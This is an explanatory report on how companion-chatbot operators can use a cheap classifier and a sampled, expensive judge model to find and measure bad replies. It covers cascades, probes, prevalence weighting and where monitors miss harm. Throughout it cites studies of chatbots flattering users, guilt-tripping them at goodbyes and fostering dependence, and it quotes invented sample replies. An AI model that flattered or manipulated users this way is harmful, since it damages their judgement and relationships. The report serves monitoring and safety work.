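# Sampling an expensive judge model in chatbot moderation: where to concentrate review and how to keep a random baseline

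## Why the judge can read only a sample

Chatbot moderation means checking a chatbot's replies against a written policy and acting on the ones that break it. A busy service produces far more replies than people can read, so operators use other models for most of the reading. In one common two-tier arrangement, a small, cheap model called the first-tier classifier gives every reply a risk score. The judge, a slower and more expensive frontier model (one of the most capable available), then checks a selected few replies against the policy and returns a verdict on each.

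A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the chatbot. An item is the unit the operator draws for review, and consists of a chatbot turn and the earlier turns shown to the judge. A flagged item is one whose first-tier score exceeds a set level, called the escalation threshold. The judge budget is the number of items the judge can read in a given period.

### What each tier costs

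The most obvious reason to have the judge read only a sample is price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a companion service handles 1,000,000 items a day, and each judge call uses 3,000 tokens for the policy, 1,000 for the conversation and 100 for a short verdict. Each call then costs 3.6 cents, so reading everything costs $36,000 a day, or about $13 million a year, while reading 5,000 items costs $180 a day. The policy figure is realistic, since *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3,000 tokens for the policy prompt used at Pinterest.

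Discounts can lower the cost. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at half price for batched calls, and cached input text, such as a policy that stays the same between calls, at a tenth of the usual input price. But a judge that reasons before it answers produces more output. At Fable prices, a verdict of 1,000 tokens instead of 100 would double the $36,000 cost.

At the list price of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, a small language model, the same million calls cost about $920 a day, so a model of that size could serve as a first tier. An activation probe is cheaper still. It is a tiny classifier that works on the internal numerical states a chatbot already computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a monitor about as capable as the chatbot itself could double the cost of running the service. The paper's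 probes matched language-model classifiers at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google DeepMind has since deployed a version of them.

The expensive model is more robust than a probe. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and multi-turn conversations remained a partly unsolved problem. Large language models handle unfamiliar material better because they are more general. The probes' weakness matters for companion chat, where harm may build up over many turns.

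A million judge calls a day is possible. Pinterest's system labels more than a million units daily with language models. But the site can show tens of millions of distinct pieces of content in a day, so Dobi and colleagues still sample, giving 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day to each of three policy areas they describe.

### Flattery and pressure in companion chat

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Two kinds of bad reply matter most in these chatbots, and users may welcome one of them.

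Sycophancy is excessive agreement, praise or validation that puts the user's wish to be agreed with above their interests. For example, a user might write that they have stopped answering their sister's calls because she forgot their birthday, and ask whether that is fair. The companion chatbot might reply that they are right to protect their peace, and that anyone who really loved them would have remembered. The reply isn't rude or obviously false, and the user would probably like it.

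Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. When given Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those who used a non-sycophantic one. Across the experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them.

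So an operator cannot rely on complaints to find this behaviour. Even for ordinary policy violations on Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and how often people saw violating content.

Manipulation is steering a user's choices by pressure, guilt or deception. For example, when a user types that it is late and they are going to bed, a companion chatbot might try to keep them in the chat by answering, "Already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you come back, then."

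That line is invented, but the pattern is real. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held short conversations with six companion apps, said goodbye 200 times on each, and classified the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics, including guilt, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none. In a follow-up experiment, people who received a neutral goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those whose chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.60. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and anger played a part across all the tactics, but enjoyment did not contribute.

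### How rare the cases are

The rates of 37% and 51% overstate how common trouble is overall, because both come from situations that the researchers chose as likely to produce it, and most turns are nothing like those. For example, De Freitas and colleagues searched 20,810 Flourish conversations and found an explicit goodbye in only 11.5%. If each of those conversations contains one goodbye, 37.4% of goodbyes draw a manipulative answer, and a conversation has 20 chatbot turns (an assumed figure), then about 0.2% of chatbot turns are manipulative farewells. This calculation combines the habits of one app's users with the replies of other apps, so only its order of magnitude is reliable.

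OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between hard tests and ordinary traffic. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model passed only 50.7% of the time when tested on replies to users who show signs of unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

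OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in real conversations, 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress...* (2025) reported 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. The estimates cover signs of attachment, not bad replies by the chatbot, and OpenAI expects that they may change materially as its methods improve. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and an app that sells companionship could well have higher rates. Still, three messages in 10,000 is the best public figure of its kind here for gauging scale.

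When the messages a classifier looks for are rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it is accurate. OpenAI compares this in a footnote to medical testing, where a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.03% of 1,000,000 messages are true cases, there are 300 to find. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 297 correct flags and 9,997 false ones, so about 3% of its flags are right. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false flags but would also miss more true cases. OpenAI therefore tolerates some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

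### One day of traffic, in invented numbers

The companion service in this example has 5,000 judge calls for 1,000,000 items a day. All its figures are invented. The operator sorts the day's items by first-tier score into three groups: those above the escalation threshold, those below it that still look risky, and everything else.

| Stratum (invented figures) | Items per day | Share that are true cases | True cases |
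|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Unflagged, high-risk | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| Rest | 900,000 | 0.05% | 450 |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 0.335% | 3,350 |

Before sampling, the operator divides all items into non-overlapping groups called strata, such as the 90,000 unflagged high-risk items. Prevalence is the share of all items that truly show the behaviour, here 3,350 in 1,000,000, or 0.335%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 2,000 in 3,350, or about 60%. An item's inclusion probability is the known chance that the operator draws it for the judge. If the operator spread the 5,000 calls evenly over the day's traffic, every item would have an inclusion probability of 0.5%.

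Social media companies define prevalence a little differently. Meta's *Prevalence* page defines it by views of violating content, since one post may reach a million people and another may reach nobody. A reply in a private chat normally has one reader, so counting items serves much the same purpose.

This classifier is better than its precision suggests. Four in five of its flags are false, but it wrongly flags only 0.8% of harmless items (8,000 of 996,650). The 1,350 harmful items it misses are hard to find. Two thirds of them are in the high-risk stratum, where they make up one item in a hundred. The other 450 are scattered among 900,000 items, or one in every 2,000.

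The example makes two assumptions. The first is that true cases are rare, which depends on a policy that counts only clear and serious ones. If the policy covered every unearned endorsement, the rates that Cheng and colleagues measured suggest that true cases would be common. The second is that the judge is perfect, an assumption the example keeps until it adds the judge's errors to the calculation. This is optimistic, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

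### Three jobs for the same 5,000 calls

An operator wants to use the judge to find cases to act on, estimate prevalence, and detect changes. The operator has to split the budget among these tasks because they require different samples.

An operator that wants to find cases so it can correct replies, help the affected users or repair the chatbot should use the judge where cases are most common. If the judge reviews 5,000 flagged items chosen at random, it will confirm about 1,000 true cases. The same number of calls spread evenly over all traffic would find about 17.

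Those 1,000 cases are a poor basis for estimating prevalence. The operator could use them to work out that the flagged stratum holds about 2,000 true cases, or 0.2% of traffic, but would have no evidence about the 1,350 true cases outside it. An unbiased estimate requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A random sample of all traffic meets that condition but gives an imprecise estimate. With 17 expected cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.17% to 0.50%.

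Survey statisticians have a better method, called inverse-probability weighting. The operator samples risky items more often than the rest, then weights each sampled item by one divided by its probability of selection, so an item with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 items. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores this way to guide the draw, never as labels, and in three policy areas this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. They also keep measurement separate from enforcement, taking no action against content or its author because of a label from the measurement sample. An operator with only 5,000 calls may not want to be so strict, since a confirmed case of manipulation is worth acting on however it was found.

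Meta likewise samples more heavily where violations are more likely. It still finds too few of the rarest kinds to estimate how common they are, so it publishes an upper limit instead, for example that no more than 4 views in 10,000 contained a certain kind of violation.

The number of confirmed cases among flagged items is an unreliable measure of change in the chatbot's behavior, because it can jump when the operator lowers the escalation threshold, even if the chatbot behaves exactly as before. A random sample drawn the same way every day avoids this problem, but it is slow to detect change. If prevalence rises by a quarter, from 0.335% to about 0.42%, the expected number of cases in 5,000 random items rises from 17 to 21, but chance alone typically moves the count by about four in either direction.

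Pinterest had this problem with its product experiments, which compare a changed version of the site with the existing one. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of such experiments running at once, too many for a separate language-model labelling run on each version and user segment. The experimenters were also often looking for small differences, but a single labelling run per version is better suited to measuring an absolute level. For routine monitoring, Dobi and colleagues average the daily estimates over seven days, and the system alerts an engineer only when that average moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect.

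## Setting up the cheap classifier and its escalation rule

The first-tier classifier scores every item, so the operator in the invented example pays to run it a million times a day. The operator has to decide what kind of model to use and what score should send an item to the judge.

### Probes, fine-tuned models and prompted models

An activation probe takes the least compute of any first tier. In its simplest form, it scores each token by multiplying each of the chatbot's internal values by a learned weight and adding up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

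How a probe combines its token scores matters in long conversations. Another Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a plain average over the whole text did worse than the smallest separate model tested, because a short harmful passage hardly moves the average. Using the highest value of a moving average across the tokens did much better. Probes also need access to the chatbot's internals, which an operator that rents its model from another company usually lacks, and a new chatbot model needs a new probe.

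A small fine-tuned model works with any chatbot because it needs only the text. Developers train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the input to such a classifier never includes the written policy. The classifier infers the policy from the examples, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

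Cunningham, Peng and colleagues express the cost of each design as a share of the cost of running the chatbot. Four separate models of increasing size cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25%. The researchers assume illustrative figures of 0.1% for a probe and 4.25% for a hybrid that retrains only the chatbot's last layer, because Anthropic keeps its model designs confidential. The probe spotted requests about biological weapons roughly as well as the 2% model, and the hybrid did roughly as well as the 25% model.

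The third option is a small prompted model, which reads the policy along with each item, as the judge does. The operator can rewrite the policy and apply it the same day. This option costs more, about $920 a day for the example's traffic with gpt-5.6-luna, and may be less accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a strict test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and match the reference label on every one. The two open models did this for 46.3% and 43.6% of items, and a larger internal system did it for 52.2%.

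According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), an extra cheap stage saves money when the share of items it settles alone is larger than its price divided by the price of the next stage. Here that ratio is $920 to $36,000, or 2.6%, and the first tier settles 99% of items, so it saves money. But once the operator has cut the judge to 5,000 calls a day, which cost $180, the first tier costs five times as much as the judge, so a cheaper first tier would save more than a cheaper judge.

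### One threshold, then two

The simplest escalation rule uses one threshold. Flagged items go to the judge, and the system treats all others as harmless. The total cost is the first tier's cost plus the judge's cost for the items sent on. If the judge read all 10,000 flagged items in the example, the total would be $920 plus $360 a day.

To stay within budget, an operator can use a recent day's scores to set a threshold that only the share of items the budget covers would exceed. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. Its method tests candidate thresholds on held-out data, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first one where the data cannot show with 90% confidence that the escalated share stays within budget. The guarantee holds only while new traffic resembles the held-out data.

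A rule with two thresholds saves more judge calls. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, an item counts as harmless if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold, and as harmful if it is at or above the upper one. Only items between the thresholds go to a language model, whose verdict is final. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade of the two could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the test covered only requests for help with cyberattacks.

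The upper threshold works only if the highest scores are nearly always right, because nobody checks them. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they chose their thresholds. In the companion example, four in five flags are false. Unless the top scores are far more reliable than that, an upper threshold would produce mostly wrong verdicts, so the example uses a single threshold and the judge decides everything above it.

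Pona and colleagues object more generally to escalating conversations with mid-range, uncertain scores. A classifier can be confidently wrong, and its uncertainty does not show whether the expensive model would do better. In one case, a user asked for the best way to damage someone's car. The cheap classifier, a probe, confidently gave the conversation a low score. The conversation ranked 100th out of 128 for uncertainty, so the uncertainty rule did not escalate it, although the larger model would have classified it correctly.

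Their alternative is to train a second probe to predict how much the larger model would improve the answer, and to escalate on that prediction. With 35% of items escalated, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the uncertainty rule. It also raised AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, by 4.0 points. The tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, with budgets that allowed 5% to 95% of items to be escalated. The companion operator can have only 0.5% of items judged and has one true case in every 300, so it may not get gains of the same size.

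### Why the first tier favours recall and keeps its score

One reason to set the threshold low is that a false alarm in the first tier costs one judge call, 3.6 cents in the example, whereas a missed case gets no further check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues likewise argue that the first stage of Anthropic's classifiers can flag much more traffic without annoying users, because a flag leads to a closer look and not to a refusal.

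But each further gain in recall costs more than the last. The table shows the effect of sending lower-scoring strata to the judge, assuming for now that the operator can pay for every call.

| Strata sent to the judge (invented figures) | Judge calls per day | Cost per day | True cases reached | Recall | Calls per additional case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged only | 10,000 | $360 | 2,000 | 60% | 5 |
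| Flagged and high-risk | 100,000 | $3,600 | 2,900 | 87% | 100 |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | $36,000 | 3,350 | 100% | 2,000 |

Confirming a case costs about 18 cents in the flagged stratum, $3.60 in the high-risk stratum and $72 in the rest. With only 5,000 judge calls, the operator cannot review even the whole flagged stratum. How to divide those calls among the strata is a separate problem. Improving the classifier would help more than lowering its threshold, because it would move true cases into the strata where confirming them costs less.

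The first tier should also pass on its score, not just a yes or no. With a score, the operator can move the threshold without retraining and can separate the 90,000 high-risk items from the 900,000 others, all of which a yes-or-no classifier would label "not flagged". The score can also improve the final verdict. For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's production system combines the scores from both stages, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier's 0.45.

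The classifier's scores don't have to be true probabilities to divide traffic into strata, as long as higher scores go with more true cases. Pona and colleagues note that safety probes are often miscalibrated, so an item with a score of 0.8 may have nothing like an 80% chance of being harmful. The later weighting uses each item's inclusion probability rather than its score, and the operator knows that probability exactly because the operator sets it.

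Getting a usable range of scores may take some work on the training data. In a 2026 talk, *SafeChat*, Bruna Pereira, an engineer at the food delivery company DoorDash, says the company first trained its classifier on very bad messages from complaints and on ordinary, harmless ones. The resulting model gave almost binary scores. A second round of training, using examples that another moderation model had graded by severity, produced more gradual scores.

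### Results from OpenAI, Anthropic and DoorDash

OpenAI uses a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner as its expensive tier. Small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed policy. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of the reasoner, then relaxes both as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute, so a two-tier system can still be expensive if the operator sends a lot of content to the second tier.

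Anthropic's figures come from classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four designs:

| Anthropic system | Compute relative to the previous generation | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
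| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Real weapons requests are presumably very rare, so the refusal rate is close to a false-alarm rate. Moving from one classifier to two stages cut costs by a factor of 5.4. An updated second-stage model accounted for a factor of three by itself, which leaves about 1.8 for the two-stage design and other changes. The cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which cost three times as much per item as the first, so the first stage made up 77% of the total cost. Replacing the first stage with a probe cut costs by a further factor of eight.

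Anthropic ran the probe-based system on live traffic for a month, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. A first stage can therefore produce many false alarms without users noticing. The earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a good cheap first stage cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. At some settings, the two models together did slightly better than the large model alone, probably because they made different mistakes and the first stage removed some of the large model's false alarms.

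DoorDash screens chat messages between customers and couriers. Pereira (2025), in a post also called *SafeChat*, describes a first version with three layers. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the others, and a slower, more precise one handled the last 0.2%. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own small model, which replaced the first two layers and handled 99.8% of messages on its own. In the 2026 talk, Pereira said more loosely that less than 10% of more than 4 million daily messages reach the language model.

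The company reports that incidents linked to verbal abuse fell by about half after the launch. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Abusive messages to a courier are also an easier target than flattery, because the recipient has a reason to complain about them.

### Blocking replies and reviewing them later

DoorDash checks each chat message before delivering it. Its small model checks most messages in under 300 milliseconds, and those that need the language model can take up to three seconds. A customer and a courier are in contact for well under an hour, so a next-day verdict is of little use. For tasks that don't require stopping anything in time, Pereira recommends running the checks in the background, which allows slower, more complex steps.

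A companion chatbot's user may come back every day for months, so a late verdict can still lead to a correction, a change in the chatbot or an offer of help. The operator can therefore run most judge calls in the background, at the half-price batch rate where one is available, and reserve real-time blocking for replies that could do serious immediate harm. OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background in some cases, so that users get a quick reply and the company can still step in afterwards.

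Blocking also requires much higher precision than review does. If the companion operator blocked every flagged reply on the first-tier score alone, it would stop 2,000 bad replies a day and 8,000 harmless ones. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested SHIELD, a prompted language model that supervises companion chats and steps in when a reply looks manipulative or otherwise inappropriate. Across five chatbot models, SHIELD cut inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8%, and 63.3% of its interventions were correct. If only 0.335% of replies were bad, as in the example, the same error rates would make more than nine in ten interventions wrong.

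For measurement, false flags in the first tier are harmless as long as the judge corrects them. But the judge must also review some of the items that the first tier labels safe, which isn't needed for blocking. An operator that both measures and blocks should log the original text of blocked replies. Otherwise it will measure what users received and mistake that for what the chatbot wrote.

### The 1,350 cases below the threshold

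In a pure cascade, the judge reads only flagged items. Even if the companion operator had all 10,000 of them judged, the 1,350 true cases outside the flagged stratum would never reach the judge, so a better judge would still miss them.

DoorDash's first layer cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they never reached the language model, which could have understood them. Pereira learned of such gaps when incidents reached the company's safety staff, and then had to collect enough examples to retrain the first layer. The operator of a companion chatbot can expect few such incident reports.

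Retraining the cheap classifier can leave its blind spots in place. QCon AI's *After It Works*, the announcement of another DoorDash talk, describes training the classifier on the language model's judgments, which lowers costs over time. If those judgments cover only escalated items, the classifier can learn to drop false alarms, but its training data won't include any case it missed.

The same gap can affect benchmarks for comparing judges. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) used six small and mid-sized language models to screen 43,851 snippets of Replika conversations collected from Reddit. A person then reviewed 2,295 conversations that at least four models had marked unsafe, and 2,123 of these became the benchmark. It excludes harm that most of the screening models overlooked, so a model's score is weak evidence of how much it would miss in ordinary traffic. Even on this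 set, the accuracy of 20 models ranged from 26% to 86%, and most had difficulty with manipulation.

The random baseline solves this problem by having the judge read some items at random, whatever their first-tier score.

### Why warm text can get a low score

The 1,350 missed cases are unlikely to be a random sample of the 3,350. A trained classifier gives high scores to text that resembles the unsafe examples in its training data. If those examples consist of threats, insults, sexual content and instructions for violence, a companion chatbot's message telling a user to "protect their peace" from a sister who forgot a birthday will resemble the safe examples. Its wording is kind, and the harm comes from its effect on the user's life. A topic filter like OpenAI's does not solve the problem either, because flattery can occur in a conversation about any topic.

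Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested general safety classifiers on simulated companion chats. Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100) of zero at naming manipulation, even with the study's companion categories or policy in the prompt. Three general language models scored between 30 and 36, and a version of Llama Guard that the researchers fine-tuned on companion dialogues scored 46. From each bad conversation, they used the text through the first harmful reply as an unsafe training example and the text before that reply as a safe one.

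A first tier only needs to separate bad replies from good ones, not name the type of harm. On that simpler task, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 77 and gpt-5.6-luna had 79, but flagging everything would have scored 76 because 62% of the test items were unsafe. Accuracy is more informative here. It was 74% for the fine-tuned model, 68% for luna and 62% for flagging everything. On the real Replika conversations of Ren and colleagues, the fine-tuned model's F1 for unsafe replies was 59, about twice that of the original Llama Guard. Training on companion material clearly helps, but neither test measures how the classifier would perform when true cases are one in 300.

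Sycophancy detectors also have the weakness of partly learning the habits of particular chatbots. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times per topic, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. In new conversations, a user expressed the opposite preference without giving reasons. If the model switched sides, its reply counted as sycophantic. This produced 290,460 labelled replies, of which 5% to 56% were sycophantic, depending on the model.

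Small detectors trained only on the text of replies from one model family, such as GPT or Gemma, averaged 66.7% AUROC on that family, where guessing would give 50%. On other families the average fell to 59.5%, and a detector trained on Gemma reached only 54.4% on GPT models. Training on several families at once worked better. The best method, trained on nine open models, reached 79.5% on GPT models that were not in its training data.

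These numbers do not transfer directly to companion chat. Jiang and colleagues studied only reversals of opinion and left out praise and emotional validation, which are more typical of companions. They also told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed clues that a real reply might contain. Some harm also cannot be identified from one reply. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that a single message carries only partial information about whether someone's use has become compulsive or exclusive.

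The drop between model families still matters to an operator because companion services change their underlying models. After a change, the old threshold may flag fewer items only because the new model's flattery is worded differently. The operator should test the first tier on replies from the new model, including some with low scores, before treating a fall in flags as an improvement.

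## Choosing the unit of review and how much context the judge sees

Before using its 5,000 judge calls, the companion operator has to choose what unit to sample and how much of the surrounding conversation to show the judge. These choices are separate, since the operator could sample a single chatbot turn at random and still show the judge a month of earlier chat. The unit determines which rate the operator can report, and the amount of context affects whether each verdict is right.

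### Turns, conversations and users

A random sample of turns estimates the share of chatbot replies that are bad, which is 0.335% in the invented example. A sample of conversations estimates the share of conversations with at least one bad reply, and a sample of users estimates the share of people who received one in a given period. These rates can differ widely. Suppose the example's million items come from 50,000 conversations with 20 chatbot turns each. If the 3,350 true cases all fell in different conversations, 6.7% of conversations would contain one, but if each affected conversation had ten, only 0.67% would be affected.

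*From Reliance to Overreliance* found a similar gap in 114 transcripts donated by Character.AI and Replika users. Its coders looked for signs of emotional overreliance in the users' messages, such as letting the chatbot decide whether their feelings were justified. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of transcripts, but in only 9.8% of 12,726 user turns. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of those turns. The figures measure users' behaviour rather than bad replies, and they come from volunteers, so they give little indication of prevalence on a whole service.

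A turn rate is good for comparing chatbot versions, since it doesn't rise merely because conversations get longer. But it doesn't show how the harm is distributed: 3,350 bad replies could reach 3,350 people once each or 100 people more than 30 times each. A conversation rate counts a chat with one bad reply the same as a chat with thirty. A user rate covers harm spread over many sessions, but the operator has to link those sessions and have the judge read much more text. The user rate also rises with the length of the period measured, so weekly and monthly rates are not comparable.

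Some patterns are hard to see in messages. The coders of the donated chats recorded compulsive returning to the chatbot only once, and they agreed on it less than on any other sign they could assess. None of the models tested as detectors found it, though one instance is too few to evaluate a detector. Login times would probably show this pattern better than any message, and checking them doesn't require the judge model.

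An operator that draws turns and then reads the whole conversation around each one will see too many long conversations. If every turn has the same chance p of selection, the chance of drawing at least one turn from a conversation of T chatbot turns is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

Here (1 − p)^T is the chance of missing every turn. With the example's p of 0.5%, the operator samples at least one turn from a 20-turn conversation 9.5% of the time and from a 200-turn conversation 63% of the time. The difference matters because companion use is very uneven. The users who donated chats had a median of 47 turns each, but a mean of 439.

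To estimate the share of conversations affected, the operator must weight each sampled conversation by the inverse of its selection probability, about 10.5 for the short conversation and 1.6 for the long one. The turn rate needs no correction, because every turn had the same chance of being sampled. Sampling whole conversations with equal probability avoids the need for weighting conversations. The operator may also deliberately oversample long or risky conversations, provided it records the selection probabilities.

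### Several turns from one conversation

Sampling several turns from each conversation saves money because the judge reads the shared context only once. But a chatbot that has just flattered a user about a quarrel will probably do it again in the next reply, so a second verdict from the same conversation adds less information than one from a different conversation.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

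1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of turns drawn from each conversation, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the verdicts on two turns from the same conversation. ρ is 0 when those verdicts are no more alike than verdicts on turns from different conversations, and 1 when they are always the same. With ten turns per conversation and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. At that design effect, 5,000 turns from 500 conversations give about as much information as 1,350 independent turns, and the confidence interval is about 1.9 times (the square root of 3.7) as wide as it would be with 5,000 independent turns.

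The 0.3 is an assumption, and an operator should calculate ρ from its own verdicts. If it draws its 5,000 turns at random from all 50,000 conversations, the loss almost disappears, because few conversations contribute more than one turn.

Clustering can still be worthwhile when the extra verdicts are cheap. Suppose one judge call covers all 20 chatbot turns in a conversation and reports only the bad ones. At the average message lengths in the donated chats, the conversation takes up about 1,600 tokens, so the call costs 4.1 cents instead of 3.6. The 5,000 calls then cover 100,000 turns. With a design effect of 6.7, those turns give as much information as about 15,000 independent turns, three times as many as with one turn per call. This works only if the judge checks 20 turns as carefully as it checks one, which the operator would have to test against human labels. The report's example uses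 one item per call.

### Harm that builds up over many turns

In an invented example, a user tells a companion chatbot on Monday that they skipped a friend's dinner, and it replies that rest matters. On Thursday they say they ignored a call from their sister, and it replies that they don't owe anyone an explanation. Two weeks later they write that they only really talk to the chatbot now, and it answers, "I'm always here for you." Each reply could pass as ordinary kindness, but over the three exchanges the chatbot approves every step of the user's withdrawal from other people.

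Whether a reply is sycophantic can also depend on what the chatbot said earlier. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a test of sycophancy in ten-turn conversations, gives the example of a user who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model might first say that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent, then call the delay deliberate once the user asks it to take their side. A judge that saw only the last reply would not know that the model had changed its position without new evidence.

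Romance scams show roughly how much a message-by-message check can miss. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) tested detectors on 83 such scams with a median length of 469 turns. A detector that read messages one at a time caught 7.1% of them, and one that followed the conversation caught all 83. The gap may be smaller in companion chat, because the single-message detector looked mainly for signs of phishing, such as suspicious links.

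A long history can change the chatbot's behaviour as well as the meaning of its replies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask a language model. The students averaged 90 queries each, and their conversations averaged 34,416 tokens.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile, a short description of the user based on that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

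| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Part of the effect does not depend on the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised the rate by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. How well a model understood the student's personality also made no significant difference. The large effect of memory profiles may come partly from the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer.

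The study involved students using a general assistant, and newer models have since overtaken all five that it tested, so its numbers don't apply to a companion app. But it suggests that an operator who tests a chatbot with empty histories may underestimate its sycophancy. Sampling live traffic avoids that problem. The operator should also log the memory profile used for each reply and show it to the judge, since the profile may explain the reply better than the last few messages.

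### Can a judge see the build-up?

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested a judge that looks for signs of a one-sided attachment to the chatbot (parasocial cues). They had Claude write 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no parasocial relationship, and ten had neither. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the whole dialogue so far and voted five times on whether it was parasocial.

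When all five votes had to agree, the judge flagged all ten parasocial dialogues and no others. With a simple majority, it also flagged six of the ten sycophantic dialogues. When one vote was enough, it also flagged nine sycophantic dialogues and three ordinary ones. The judge tended to flag flattery as attachment, so a rubric should record the two separately.

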